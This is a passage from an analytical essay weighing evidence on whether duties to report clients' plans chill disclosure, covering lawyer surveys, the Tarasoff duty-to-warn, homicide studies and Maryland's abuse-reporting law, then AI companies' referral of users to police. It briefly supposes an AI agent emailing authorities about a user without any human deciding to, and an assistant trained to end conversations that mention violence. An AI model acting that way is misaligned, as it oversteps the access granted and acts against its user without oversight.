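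Leong reads this as a sign that permission to disclose did not affect people's willingness to consult lawyers. That seems too generous, because "fewer than 25%" could still be a significant loss in the receptive group, although someone who is "less willing" to see a lawyer may still go. Also, someone who reads about a kidnapping is likely to think of the victim's family rather than imagine being the kidnapper, and few people can say with any confidence how freely they would talk to a lawyer in the kidnapper's place.

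One answer, about what people had done, supports the candor argument. Nearly 30% of those who had consulted a lawyer said they had shared information they would have been unwilling to disclose without a guarantee of confidentiality. Zacharias was cautious about this result. Since so many lawyers never mentioned confidentiality, some of these clients were probably relying on a promise nobody had made to them. He suggested they may have valued confidentiality because they saw lawyers as honorable professionals who are customarily discreet. If so, they were trusting lawyers' character more than a rule, and a narrow exception to the rule might not weaken that trust.

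Zacharias acknowledged that the people in his group were too few and too alike to support firm conclusions. The two percentages for lawyers match 14 and 37 people out of 62, which suggests that about 62 lawyers took part. He concluded only that critics of strict confidentiality were right to demand more evidence.

### The Yale survey of 1962

Zacharias had modeled his survey on one in *Functional Overlap Between the Lawyer and Other Professionals*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1962. For that study, 108 laypeople and 125 lawyers filled in questionnaires about privilege, so they had to imagine a lawyer answering questions in court rather than telephoning the police.

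About half of the laypeople consulted lawyers, or would have, without knowing that the privilege protected them. Of the 108, 32 thought that a lawyer had to reveal a client's confidences if another lawyer asked for them in court, and 21 did not know. About half also said that they would be "less likely to make free and complete disclosure" without the privilege. Only 49 believed that lawyers should refuse to reveal confidences in court.

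Lawyers had more faith in the privilege than laypeople did, and 90 of the 125 lawyers believed that it encouraged disclosure. The laypeople seem to have cared more about the kind of professional than about the privilege. Thornburg notes that they were more willing to talk to a divorce lawyer without any privilege than to a marriage counselor.

Zacharias also concluded from these results that people preferred rules against disclosure, but that a substantial majority would go on using lawyers even if secrecy were limited. If half of the public would say less but most would still come, a weaker rule would mainly lead clients to withhold information, rather than avoid lawyers. That would do little to help the builder's bank, because he would withhold the invoices.

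The survey's chief weakness is that it did not measure how much less people would disclose. Someone who would leave out one embarrassing detail and someone who would conceal a fraud both count as "less likely" to disclose fully. The survey also had no questions about planned harm, and the lawyers and laypeople answered different questions, so the gap between them is hard to measure exactly.

### Executives and their lawyers

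Vincent Alexander's *The Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege* (1989) examined whether corporate clients know the rules better, using 182 interviews in New York City with corporate lawyers, executives, and federal judges and magistrates. About 74% of the lawyers thought that all or nearly all senior managers believed the privilege covered what they told counsel. Only 40.2% were confident that middle managers commonly knew of it, and the lawyers thought awareness was lower still among ordinary employees, whom Alexander did not interview.

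He asked the executives what they would do if the privilege were qualified instead of absolute, meaning a court could sometimes set it aside. 69.2% said they would seek legal advice just as often. One explained that a company has to run its business and that the privilege is "only one of many factors to worry about." Executives mentioned the privilege as a reason for confiding in lawyers, but they gave more weight to their trust in the particular lawyer. Leong reasonably cautions that the privilege may be part of what creates that trust.

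Alexander's results suggest that a qualified privilege would leave most communication unchanged but make senior executives somewhat less candid, especially in writing. That could still be important, because senior executives are the people most likely to know about a large fraud, and a lawyer who receives no memo about it has less information. But the executives said how often they would seek advice, and someone can consult a lawyer every week without mentioning the one matter that worries him.

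Alexander wrote that his findings measured only what respondents felt about the privilege, and he suspected that they had exaggerated its role as an incentive. Thornburg thinks all surveys of lawyers and clients share this flaw, because both groups have a stake in keeping the privilege. If she is right about the direction of the bias, the true chilling effect is smaller than the surveys suggest. But the bias could also run the other way, because few people like to tell an interviewer that they would hide things from their own lawyer, and executives have a particular reason not to.

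An employee who talks to the company's lawyer is in a position similar to that of a client whose lawyer may report him. The privilege belongs to the company, so the board can waive it even if he objects, and the lawyer is likely to tell management what he says. Leong concludes that the privilege gives such an employee little additional reason to be frank. Companies still get information from their staff, perhaps partly because they can order them to talk. Paul Rice, who wrote a leading treatise on the privilege, suggests that the threat of sanctions often makes employees disclose facts that count against them. A private client like the builder is under no such pressure, so evidence from companies may understate how much reporting would reduce his candor.

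### Why lawyers' predictions are weak evidence

The most one-sided survey result in the debate comes from lawyers. In March 2005 the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) twice emailed its 12,000 members a survey asking whether there would be a "chill" in what clients told them "if the privilege did not offer protection." Of the 363 who answered that question, 346 (95.3%) said yes. NACDL's *The Attorney-Client Privilege Is Under Attack* presents the result as showing that a "weakening" of the privilege chills frank discussion.

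The lawyers had not said that. They were asked to imagine that the privilege gave no protection at all, which is a much larger change than a new exception, and Zacharias's results show how much that difference matters. The question also didn't ask how much less clients would disclose, so even a critic such as Fischel, who concedes that clients may tell their lawyers less under weaker confidentiality, could have answered yes.

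It is also unclear whom the answers represent. Only 365 lawyers replied, about 3% of those who received the email, although many of the others did not represent companies and had little reason to reply. The survey's title, *Is the Attorney-Client Privilege Under Attack?*, probably attracted lawyers who thought it was. The Association of Corporate Counsel, the professional body for lawyers employed by companies, had initiated the survey and written the template, and it surveyed its own members with a reworded version. Both associations were campaigning to stop prosecutors from pressing companies under investigation to waive the privilege.

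A larger survey followed in 2006, with 676 replies from in-house lawyers and 538 from lawyers at outside firms. Its thirteen sponsors included the two lawyers' associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the American Civil Liberties Union. They presented the results to Congress and to the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines. NACDL's *The Decline Of the Attorney-Client Privilege in the Corporate Context* acknowledges that the sponsors were not statisticians and could not claim that the sample represented the profession. Most of the survey's questions concerned prosecutors' demands for waiver, so the answers may be informative about those demands but offer little evidence about reporting exceptions.

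Even a disinterested lawyer would be poorly placed to judge whether clients disclose less when lawyers may report them. If the builder leaves out the invoices, his lawyer sees an ordinary client with an ordinary loan. She may occasionally discover an omission later, but she cannot count the ones she never discovers, and she cannot compare her clients with the same people under another rule. Years of practice can teach her a great deal about what clients do with advice, but much less about what they would have told her if the rule were different.

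In studies that asked about both sides, lawyers seem to overrate how much secrecy matters to clients. The Yale survey found such a gap, and a 1983 study of corporate lawyers by University of Iowa students, which Thornburg summarizes, found a wider one. In the Iowa study, 69.3% of the lawyers had at some time raised confidentiality when interviewing employees, but employees showed concern about it only 28.8% of the time, and there was no statistically significant association between lawyers raising it and employees showing concern. Alexander found that in-house lawyers, who work alongside their clients, were significantly less likely than outside lawyers to think the privilege was necessary for candor.

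Lawyers have reasons to value the privilege besides client candor. Alexander reports that 64 of 95 lawyers had raised it with a client to encourage candor at least once in the previous five years. But 70% said their purpose was often solely to keep material from an opponent in litigation. Lawyers who find the privilege indispensable in litigation may easily come to believe that it is also indispensable for getting clients to speak candidly.

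Some comments in the 2005 survey are more valuable than its percentages because they describe what lawyers saw. In numerous interviews, one respondent had warned employees that the company might later waive the privilege and give their statements to the government. He sensed that they became more hesitant, though most felt they had little choice but to cooperate. Potential targets of an investigation stopped cooperating altogether. This is one lawyer's impression, and the targets were worried about past conduct. Still, it is consistent with the possibility that a warning makes little difference to most people but silences the few with the most to hide, which would not show up in the average client's answer.

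### Comparing states with different rules

States' rules differ enough that comparing them could provide better evidence. If the builder's lawyer practiced in New Jersey and the false invoices were likely to cause the bank a substantial loss, she would have to report the plan to the authorities. In Kansas she could choose whether to report it. In California she would have to keep the secret, because the state's exception covers only criminal acts likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. If reporting exceptions discourage disclosure, clients in New Jersey should tell their lawyers less about planned frauds than similar clients in California.

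Thornburg rejected this approach for studying the privilege itself. She argued that every American court system recognizes the privilege in some form, and that foreign systems differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Her objection applies much less to a study of reporting exceptions, because these vary among American states with otherwise similar legal systems. Such a study also would not need access to privileged conversations. Zacharias got his figure of 11.3% by asking clients whether they had withheld anything, without asking what it was, and a researcher could ask clients in several states the same question.

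No study appears to have compared how much clients disclose in states that require lawyers to report planned crimes or frauds, states that permit it, and states that forbid it. Of the client surveys described here, Zacharias's covered one county, Alexander's covered one city, and the Yale survey did not compare states.

The closest substitute for direct evidence concerns government lawyers. Leong notes that four states (Arkansas, Maine, North Dakota and Oklahoma) adopted a rule of evidence that gives public bodies attorney-client privilege only for communications about a pending investigation, claim or action, and only if a court finds that disclosure would seriously impair the public body's handling of the matter. Rice counts seven states whose open-government laws abolish the government's privilege, and says that nobody has reported adverse consequences.

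Between November 2005 and January 2006, Leong interviewed 25 government lawyers, 20 from state attorney general's offices, each in a different state, and five who represented municipalities. Most said their clients were not preoccupied with the possibility that their communications would become public. They also thought that any unnoticed loss of candor did not stop them from representing their clients effectively. One lawyer in a state with the restrictive rule said his office behaved "as though there is no privilege." Another lawyer in such a state thought most people did not know about the restriction.

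Leong takes this as strong evidence that government clients do not need an absolute privilege, but it better supports the more modest conclusion that government offices can function without one. Her lawyers were no better placed than the NACDL's to notice what clients left out, so it would be inconsistent to rely on one group's impressions and dismiss the other's. As she acknowledges, her sample was not random and her questions varied between interviews. Officials are also used to scrutiny from journalists and public-records requests, so the privilege may add less to their sense of security than it does to a private client's. Rice's point about the seven states has a similar weakness, since no one reports an adverse consequence when an official quietly stops asking for legal advice.

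### The 2003 amendment and the SEC's rules

Rule changes offer a second kind of test, because a researcher can compare the same clients, or at least the same state, before and after. Opponents of the ABA's 2003 financial exceptions, such as Varner, feared that companies would use outside lawyers less or tell them less. Supporters replied that the exceptions would not really deter companies or individuals from consulting lawyers. FindLaw observed that both sides seemed to be arguing about how clients would behave, but neither offered evidence of how clients respond to different rules. It concluded that the real disagreement was philosophical.

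Fox (2004), who sat on the ABA commission that reviewed the Model Rules between 1997 and 2002, recalls that it held hearings, asked for comments, traveled around the country, and heard from clients and lawyers. Hearings are a good way to learn what people fear from a rule, but they can't establish whether clients would behave as the witnesses expected, and the witnesses are unlikely to include anyone planning a fraud.

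Nobody seems to have tested the predictions by comparing how much clients told their lawyers before and after the 2003 exceptions applied to them. Leong, who finished her interviews in 2006, still described Alexander's 1980s study as the only empirical work on the corporate privilege. Five years later Klingele wrote that research on what lawyers tell clients was limited, and cited Zacharias's survey and one from the early 1990s.

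A study of the amendment would have to start from state rules, because the ABA's text binds nobody until a state adopts it. The new exceptions for fraud added little in a state such as Kansas, whose rule lets lawyers report any crime a client intends, so researchers could usefully compare clients there with clients in states where the exceptions were new. They could test one of Varner's predictions directly by counting how often companies hired outside lawyers. His prediction that clients would leave out troublesome facts would be much harder to test afterward, because researchers would need a survey from before the change to know what clients used to disclose.

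The rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act look even more promising. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after the same accounting scandals that led the ABA to change its mind. The rules require a lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation to report it to the company's senior officers and, if they do not respond appropriately, to its board. She may also tell the SEC, without the company's consent, to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. *Place-Based Versus Practice-Based Norms for American Lawyers* points out that the rules apply only to lawyers who represent publicly traded companies. Private companies can therefore serve as a comparison group.

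If these rules discouraged candor, executives of public companies should have become less open with their lawyers after 2003, while executives of private companies should not have. The comparison would be complicated because Sarbanes-Oxley also imposed new accounting duties on public companies, and prosecutors were demanding waivers at about the same time. A researcher would have to separate executives' fear of the company's lawyer from their fear of its auditors and the Justice Department. Even so, it would have been informative to know whether the two groups differed greatly.

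The 2006 lawyers' survey could have provided this comparison, since 51% of its in-house respondents worked for private companies and 35% for publicly traded ones outside the Fortune 500. But its sponsors wanted to document pressure from prosecutors, so they asked about that instead. As with the ABA's amendment, there appears to be no before-and-after study of how the SEC's rules affected disclosure.

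### Clients who do not know the exceptions

If researchers compared New Jersey with California and found no difference in what clients told their lawyers, the result would be hard to interpret. Clients in New Jersey might know that their lawyers must report planned frauds and talk anyway, or they might never have heard of the rule. The researchers would therefore have to ask clients what they believed about the reporting rules as well as what they disclosed.

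If, as Zacharias's figures suggest, 27.1% of clients heard about confidentiality from their first lawyer and 28% of those conversations included the exceptions, then fewer than 8% of clients learned of the exceptions from that lawyer. This estimate is crude because it combines clients' answers with lawyers', and because people also pick up ideas about lawyers from friends, books and television. But if 15.1% of the informed clients then withheld something, the share of all clients who disclose fully would fall by only about one percentage point. A comparison of two states would need well over ten thousand clients in each to detect that reliably.

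Lawyers seem to agree that the public is uninformed. Only 17 respondents to the NACDL's 2005 survey ticked a statement that the general public understands the exceptions to the privilege. Many clients also underestimate how much confidentiality they have, like the 32 laypeople in the Yale survey who thought lawyers had to reveal confidences in court.

Even a well-informed client can't always know whether the privilege protects what he says. An executive who asks a company lawyer for advice that is partly legal and partly commercial will find out only later, if a dispute reaches court, whether a judge thinks the legal part predominated. State and federal courts may also disagree about which employees the privilege covers. Thornburg infers that such unpredictable protection can have at most a marginal effect on what people say. The inference is plausible for an executive who understands the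 uncertainty, but it fails for one who wrongly believes the privilege is secure, because his candor depends on what he believes.

Many lawyers prefer not to correct that belief. The criminal defense lawyers in a New Jersey survey by Leslie Levin generally did not mention the exceptions to confidentiality because they feared discouraging useful disclosures. At ABA discussions about its standards for defense lawyers, Klingele heard numerous lawyers say that clients should be promised absolute confidentiality. They argued that the promise made communication easier and that, in their experience, lawyers very rarely disclosed anything. The ABA's 1993 standards told defense lawyers to explain the extent of their confidentiality, and the official commentary asked them to cover its limits fully and clearly. The proposed revision that Klingele examined told them to say that the privilege "strongly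 protects" communications, and no longer explicitly required them to explain its scope.

This practice weakens the bar's case against new exceptions. If lawyers do not tell clients about the exceptions, adding another will do little to reduce candor, at least at first. If lawyers did tell them, Zacharias's survey suggests that about one client in seven would withhold something. A lawyer who hides the exceptions is therefore misleading every client to preserve the candor of a minority, most of whom probably have nothing to say that she would report.

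A lawyer who falsely promises complete secrecy harms the clients who have something to disclose. Suppose the builder's lawyer makes that promise, hears about the invoices, fails to dissuade him and then warns the bank. She has protected the bank, but she got his confession by misleading him. If she had explained the exception first, he might have kept quiet, or he might have asked whether it covered a plan he had not yet carried out, which would have given her a chance to talk him out of it. Her false promise would also be hard to repeat, because once the builder's friends hear what happened to him, they will know about the exception and have reason to doubt whatever else their own lawyers tell them about secrecy.

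## What happened when therapists and doctors had to report

Nobody appears to have compared what clients told their lawyers before and after a reporting rule changed, but researchers have made similar comparisons for therapists. Courts and legislatures imposed reporting duties on therapists at known dates, in some states but not others. The duties concern violence and child abuse, so the people they might silence include some who could do serious harm. Treating a violent patient is also largely a matter of steering him away from violence. Therapy is therefore the closest human test of the candor argument, although far more people have argued about these duties than have measured their effects.

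### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have him committed. Officers took Poddar into custody, decided that he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then told the staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October. (This is the account in her parents' complaint. The court had to decide whether they could sue if it was true.)

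Moore reported his patient to the police, but the report did not protect the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California therefore set a duty broader than calling the police. A therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking other steps.

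The university and the American Psychiatric Association had told the court that such a duty would keep violence-prone people away from therapy and hamper the treatment of others. The majority called this forecast "dubious" for two reasons. First, in an earlier case about compelled testimony, a psychiatrist's lawyers had predicted that psychotherapy could not survive without full secrecy, and the court saw no sign that ruling against him had done any damage. Second, since 1965 California's evidence code had denied the privilege to communications that a therapist needed to disclose to prevent danger. Patients had therefore never been guaranteed complete confidentiality, and the majority would not assume that therapy works only for those who don't know this.

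Neither reason is strong. The court had seen no damage from the earlier ruling, but it cited nobody who had looked for any. An exception that lets a judge hear testimony alarms a patient much less than a phone call to the person he has been talking about.

Justice Clark, in dissent, predicted the opposite. He thought the new duty was "certain to result in a net increase in violence," for three reasons. Some potentially violent people would stay away from treatment. Others would come but hold back what the therapist needed to know. Even patients who told their therapists everything would be harder to treat, because treatment works through trust in the therapist. In the model above, the first two effects lower disclosure (d1) and the third lowers steering (s).

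Clark's only evidence on candor was a 1962 Yale survey, in which five of every seven people said they would be less likely to disclose everything to a psychiatrist without an assurance of confidentiality. The survey's weaknesses as evidence about lawyers also apply to therapists.

He had better evidence on mistaken reports. Psychiatrists had judged 989 patients too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but a U.S. Supreme Court decision forced the state to transfer them there. Within a year, only seven had been sent back for dangerous acts or threats. The majority accepted that therapists often predict violence wrongly and that few threats made in therapy are carried out. It considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims."

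The two sides disagreed about facts, and their claims became testable because other states adopted versions of the duty at different times over the next three decades, while a few never did.

### Willingness, disclosure and harm

Researchers have measured three outcomes: what people say they would tell a doctor or therapist (stated willingness), what patients actually told them (observed disclosure), and whether more people were hurt (final harm).

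A change in one of these outcomes does not establish a change in another. Someone may tell a researcher that he would keep quiet and then, in distress, tell his therapist everything. A real drop in disclosure may leave victims no worse off if therapists could not have changed what the silent patients did, or if warnings prevent enough harm to offset the lost disclosure. A rise in violence may have nothing to do with candor. The study with the best-controlled comparison measured only stated willingness to disclose, and the study that measured deaths had no data on what patients said.

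### A randomized trial with teenagers

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) reports a trial with 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California. Each student listened to one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, in which the doctor promised unconditional confidentiality, promised it with conditions, or did not mention it. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

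Each student heard a randomly assigned recording, so differences between the groups should reflect what the doctor said. Of the students who heard nothing about confidentiality, 39% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise. The share willing to seek care in future was also higher among students who heard a promise, at 67% compared with 53%.

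A reporting exception replaces an unconditional promise with a conditional one, so the most relevant comparison is between the two groups that heard a promise. Of the students who heard the unconditional promise, 72% would return, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional one. That is a proportional fall of 14%, although with fewer than 200 students in each group, the true figure could plausibly be between 1% and 25%. If disclosure fell by the same proportion, the exception would still be worthwhile in the stubborn group, but it may or may not be in the receptive group, where the limit is 12%.

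However, coming back is not the same as disclosing, and probably few of these students were planning to hurt anyone. Most of the visits lost because confidentiality was conditional would have been about things the doctor could have kept secret. Ford and colleagues called for research on how to explain the limits of confidentiality without putting off adolescents who have routine or nonreportable concerns.

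An earlier survey of high school students, *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), suggests that many teenagers start out wary. Of those with a regular source of care, 86% would see their regular doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private. About a third knew they had a right to confidentiality for specific health issues. Some of the gap between 86% and 57% is probably due to embarrassment, which no legal rule would remove.

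Experiments with adults have also found that confidentiality affects what people say they would disclose. Nowell and Spruill (1993) found that students were less willing to disclose to a therapist under limited confidentiality than under absolute confidentiality. Among psychotherapy patients, Taube and Elwork (1990) found that the effect of confidentiality law depended on how well informed patients were about it and whether the facts could have legal consequences for them. This supports the worry that the small average effect in Zacharias's survey of legal clients could hide a large one among the few people with something reportable to disclose.

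Patients may hardly react to a rule they haven't been told about. Shuman and Weiner's 1982 study of the psychotherapist privilege found little sign that patients relied on the privilege when deciding whether to seek treatment or speak freely. They relied more on the therapist's ethics, much as the clients in Zacharias's study seem to have relied on lawyers' character. But patients who don't care about the privilege could still be frightened by a therapist's duty to call the police.

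### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction by examining whether homicides rose in states that adopted a duty to warn. Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), contains an earlier version that explains the method and estimates in detail.

Edwards sorted the states by law and by date. A mandatory law requires the therapist to act on a credible threat, and a discretionary law only protects a therapist who chooses to break confidentiality. He then fitted an equation to each state's homicide rate for each year from 1981 to 2003:

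ln(homicide rate) = α × mandatory duty + β × discretionary duty + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Louisiana being more violent than Vermont, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country. The law's estimated effect then comes from how a state's homicide rate moved relative to other states' rates once its law was in place. If homicides rose by 3% in a state that adopted a duty and fell by 2% everywhere else, the equation would attribute a rise of about 5% to the law, unless one of the controls explained it. Edwards's controls included unemployment, income, age, race, police spending, beer taxes, cocaine, other crimes and state politics, and he let each state have its own long-run trend.

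The table converts his main estimates into percentages. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors. He used two starting dates because laws rarely take effect on January 1.

| | Mandatory duty | Discretionary duty |
|---|---|---|
| All homicides, counting the law from the year it passed | +6% (0% to +12%) | 0% (−10% to +11%) |
| All homicides, counting from the first full year | +5% (+1% to +9%) | +1% (−9% to +13%) |
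| Homicides by non-strangers, from the year it passed | +13% (+5% to +22%) | +6% (−15% to +33%) |
| Homicides by non-strangers, from the first full year | +10% (+2% to +18%) | +2% (−17% to +26%) |

Edwards estimates that a mandatory duty raises homicides by 5%, or 4.35 more deaths per million people a year. The effect was larger when he left out killings by strangers. He had expected this because the duty usually applies only when the therapist can identify the victim. This pattern is some of his best evidence, since a general crime wave would not obviously produce it.

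He also checked whether the laws were a response to crime instead of a cause of it. Homicides did not rise in the two years before a law passed. Duties created by courts seemed to have much the same effect as those created by legislatures, although a judge deciding a negligence suit is less likely than a legislator to be reacting to the crime rate. When he replaced homicide with car theft, larceny and robbery, only three of 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance.

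His test with manslaughter is less reassuring. Edwards argues that a duty to warn should not affect manslaughter, because a killing that someone has discussed with a therapist beforehand would not count as manslaughter. He reports no significant effect, but in the usable version of this test the plausible range for a mandatory duty runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%. A test that imprecise could not have detected a spurious rise of 5%. (Another manslaughter table in the dissertation repeats nearly all the figures from the main homicide table, apparently by mistake.)

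### Differences between states

The equation controls for lasting differences between states, but not for temporary ones. Of the 26 states that Edwards codes as acquiring a mandatory or probable duty between 1981 and 2003, 18 did so from 1985 to 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading through some cities and not others. Year effects cannot account for an epidemic that reaches states at different times, and a steady trend for each state fits a rise and fall poorly. Edwards controls for cocaine, but he had to combine drug arrests for later years with drug deaths for earlier ones, and he acknowledges that good national measures of crack use are scarce. California does not contribute to the main before-and-after comparison, because *Tarasoff* came five years before his data begin.

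One of Edwards's own results suggests that his equation misses something. He estimated the effect separately for Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina, where courts had indicated that they would impose the duty when the right case arrived. Homicides by non-strangers fell there by 16% or 18%, depending on the starting date. There is no obvious reason why a duty would reduce homicides when courts only hint at it but increase them when courts impose it. More likely, homicide rates in a handful of states can move this much for other reasons, in which case a rise of 5% or even 13% elsewhere is weaker evidence that the duty increases homicides.

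Another difficulty is how the laws are coded. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, some of the 37 state statutes apply only to imminent danger and others to serious danger, and only some require a specific threat. Treating all mandatory laws as the same gives an average effect that may not match that of any particular law. Edwards also controls for the suicide rate, although in a separate paper, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013), he treats suicide as something the laws might change. If they do change it, controlling for it could hide part of their effect on mental health, or distort it.

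The size of the effect is also a little surprising. Edwards cites research from the United Kingdom that attributes about 10% of homicides to people recently in contact with mental health services. If the American share is similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean that the duty increased killings by such people by half. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people who would have been in treatment without the law, and he may be right. But if the whole rise comes from lost treatment, therapists in a state of five million people used to prevent at least 22 killings a year that now happen, on top of any that the warnings prevent. That success rate would be remarkable, since therapists told the court that they could not reliably predict who would be violent.

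### Silent patients or cautious therapists

Even if the rise is real and the laws caused it, it might not come from a chilling effect. Patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, as the candor argument predicts, but therapists who fear a lawsuit may also turn away risky patients, who then go untreated even though they were willing to talk. Edwards says he does not try to determine which of these explanations matters most.

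Edwards does collect surveys of therapists, and they offer some support for each. In one survey, 86% of psychologists knew about the *Tarasoff* duty. In another, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in a 1993 survey, 60% felt that patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Psychologists also reported being 30% more likely than before to commit patients involuntarily, which may frighten patients but should itself prevent some violence. Edwards warns that therapists have an incentive to exaggerate the harm done by a law that exposes them to lawsuits. Like lawyers, therapists also cannot count disclosures that are never made to them.

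Discretionary laws could help to separate the explanations. They give patients nearly as much reason to worry as mandatory laws do, because therapists may still report them, but they don't make therapists liable for staying silent. If homicides rose equally under both kinds of law, frightened patients would be the likelier cause, whereas a rise only under mandatory laws would point to cautious therapists. Edwards found a rise only under mandatory laws, but his estimates for discretionary laws are too imprecise to rule out an equal rise. They therefore don't settle whether permission to report chills disclosure as much as a duty does, as the Kansas comment assumes. They also give only weak support to Edwards's recommendation that states replace mandatory duties with discretionary ones or none.

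Researchers could learn more from treatment records. If patients were staying away, fewer people with violent thoughts would begin therapy after a law passed. If patients were hiding those thoughts, they would attend as often as before, but their therapists' notes would mention fewer threats. And if therapists were turning them away, patients with violent histories would call more therapists before finding one who would treat them.

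Edwards's work makes it harder to dismiss Clark's prediction as the majority did. It is the only study here that counts deaths, and it did not find the drop in deaths that the majority hoped for. But a single set of estimates, some barely distinguishable from zero, is not enough to show that the duty to warn causes deaths. It is even weaker evidence that any such deaths happen because patients stay silent.

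### Child abusers in treatment in Maryland

The most direct evidence on disclosure comes from Maryland, which once exempted psychiatrists who treated pedophiles from its child abuse reporting law. Peters (1991) writes in *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* that the state ended the exemption in 1990, when it extended the duty to report to all health professionals, including those treating sex offenders. After the change, a man who told his psychiatrist that he had abused a child could expect her to tell the authorities.

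Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues Malin and Dean studied the effects of a law requiring therapists to report child abuse. They found that the law had led adult offenders to avoid treatment because a report could result in criminal penalties, according to the Los Angeles Times' 1991 article *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*. Berlin concluded that fewer abused children were being identified and fewer offenders were getting psychiatric help.

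If this is right, the law failed even at finding victims, which is how legislators usually justify a reporting duty. If nearly everyone with something reportable to disclose stops talking, almost nothing is left to report, however well the authorities respond. Even in the stubborn group, an exception to confidentiality could not make up for so large a loss of disclosure.

The men in Berlin's study also resemble the people the candor argument is about much more than Ford's students do. They had done serious harm, might do it again, and had a great deal to lose from a report. The effect among them contrasts with the small effects in general surveys, as one would expect if a reporting rule mainly silences the people it targets.

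Still, this was research by clinicians on the treatment of sex offenders in one state, and it had no comparison state to show what would have happened without the law. Some offenders may have sought help elsewhere. Clinicians who opposed the law may also have affected the result. Peters describes a prominent Maryland psychiatrist who revealed that he had intentionally evaded the reporting law. If a therapist warns patients off certain subjects to avoid hearing anything reportable, recorded disclosures will fall partly because of his warnings. A count of disclosures also does not measure whether more children were abused. The law may have deterred some abuse, but it may also have led to more by keeping offenders out of treatment.

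Maryland's experience may not apply everywhere, either. *Child Abuse Reporting Laws*, an article in a psychiatric journal, notes that some states require reports only from professionals who have seen the abused child, while others require them however the professional learned of the abuse. A confession in therapy would trigger a report under the broader laws, but perhaps not under the narrower ones. Comparing offenders' willingness to enter treatment in the two groups of states would therefore be a good test of Berlin's conclusion.

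### What carries over to an AI assistant

A user who believes that an AI company may refer his conversation to the police has the same reason to keep quiet about a crime as the offenders who stayed away in Maryland. Stigma probably matters too. Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who had attempted suicide soon after a health care visit at which they had reported no suicidal thoughts. Some had not been having such thoughts at the time, but others had hidden them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy. An assistant that can alert other people may provoke the same fears, even in a user who finds software easier to talk to than a doctor.

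Other features of therapy apply less easily to AI assistants. A therapist may see the same patient every week for a year. If the patient starts leaving things out, the therapist may notice, and the patient may come to trust her enough to tell her later. Clark's claim that a report destroys the means of treatment depends on this kind of relationship. A user who asks an assistant a question and closes the window has less of a relationship to lose, but also less reason to come back and say more.

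A licensed therapist can also do more with a disclosure than an AI assistant can. She knows the patient's name and history, can see him again the next day, and can try to have him admitted to a hospital. The *Tarasoff* majority measured her duty by the skill that members of her profession ordinarily have. An assistant may not steer people as well as she does, and if it doesn't, each lost disclosure does less harm to potential victims, as in the stubborn group. Reports about a user nobody has met may also be less accurate and less effective, so less silence would be worth accepting in exchange for them.

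Some people have proposed extending the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies. A therapist who fears a lawsuit can decline to treat a dangerous patient, and a company with the same fear could train its assistant to end any conversation in which a user mentions violence. A user who was willing to disclose a violent plan would then lose the chance of being talked out of it.

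## How AI companies and models come to report users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, report some users to the police. They began doing so without a *Tarasoff* duty requiring it. In every referral described below, the company decided to contact the authorities after software flagged a conversation or the company learned of it some other way. An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email by itself, could also contact the authorities without any human deciding that it should. A user who worries that "the AI" will report him may have either in mind, but the companies have written very different rules for the two.

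### From an automated flag to the police

In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, the company describes a process with four steps.

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and tools that recognize copies of known files.
2. When the software flags an account or a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
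3. Staff investigate the escalated cases in more depth and rate the overall risk using "structured criteria," which the April statement does not list.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

Most cases that lead to any action end at the second step, with a ban or another penalty that the user can appeal. At the fourth step, OpenAI does not require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a date, because someone may be about to attack without naming all three. That makes sense for catching dangerous people, but it means a user cannot know which remarks would be enough.

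The human steps matter because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI claimed 800 million a week in October 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 of them, or 8,000 people, is planning serious violence. Software that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of everyone else would send reviewers 7,200 dangerous users and about 80,000 harmless ones. If the reviewers then dismissed 99% of the harmless users, about 800 would still go on to the next step.

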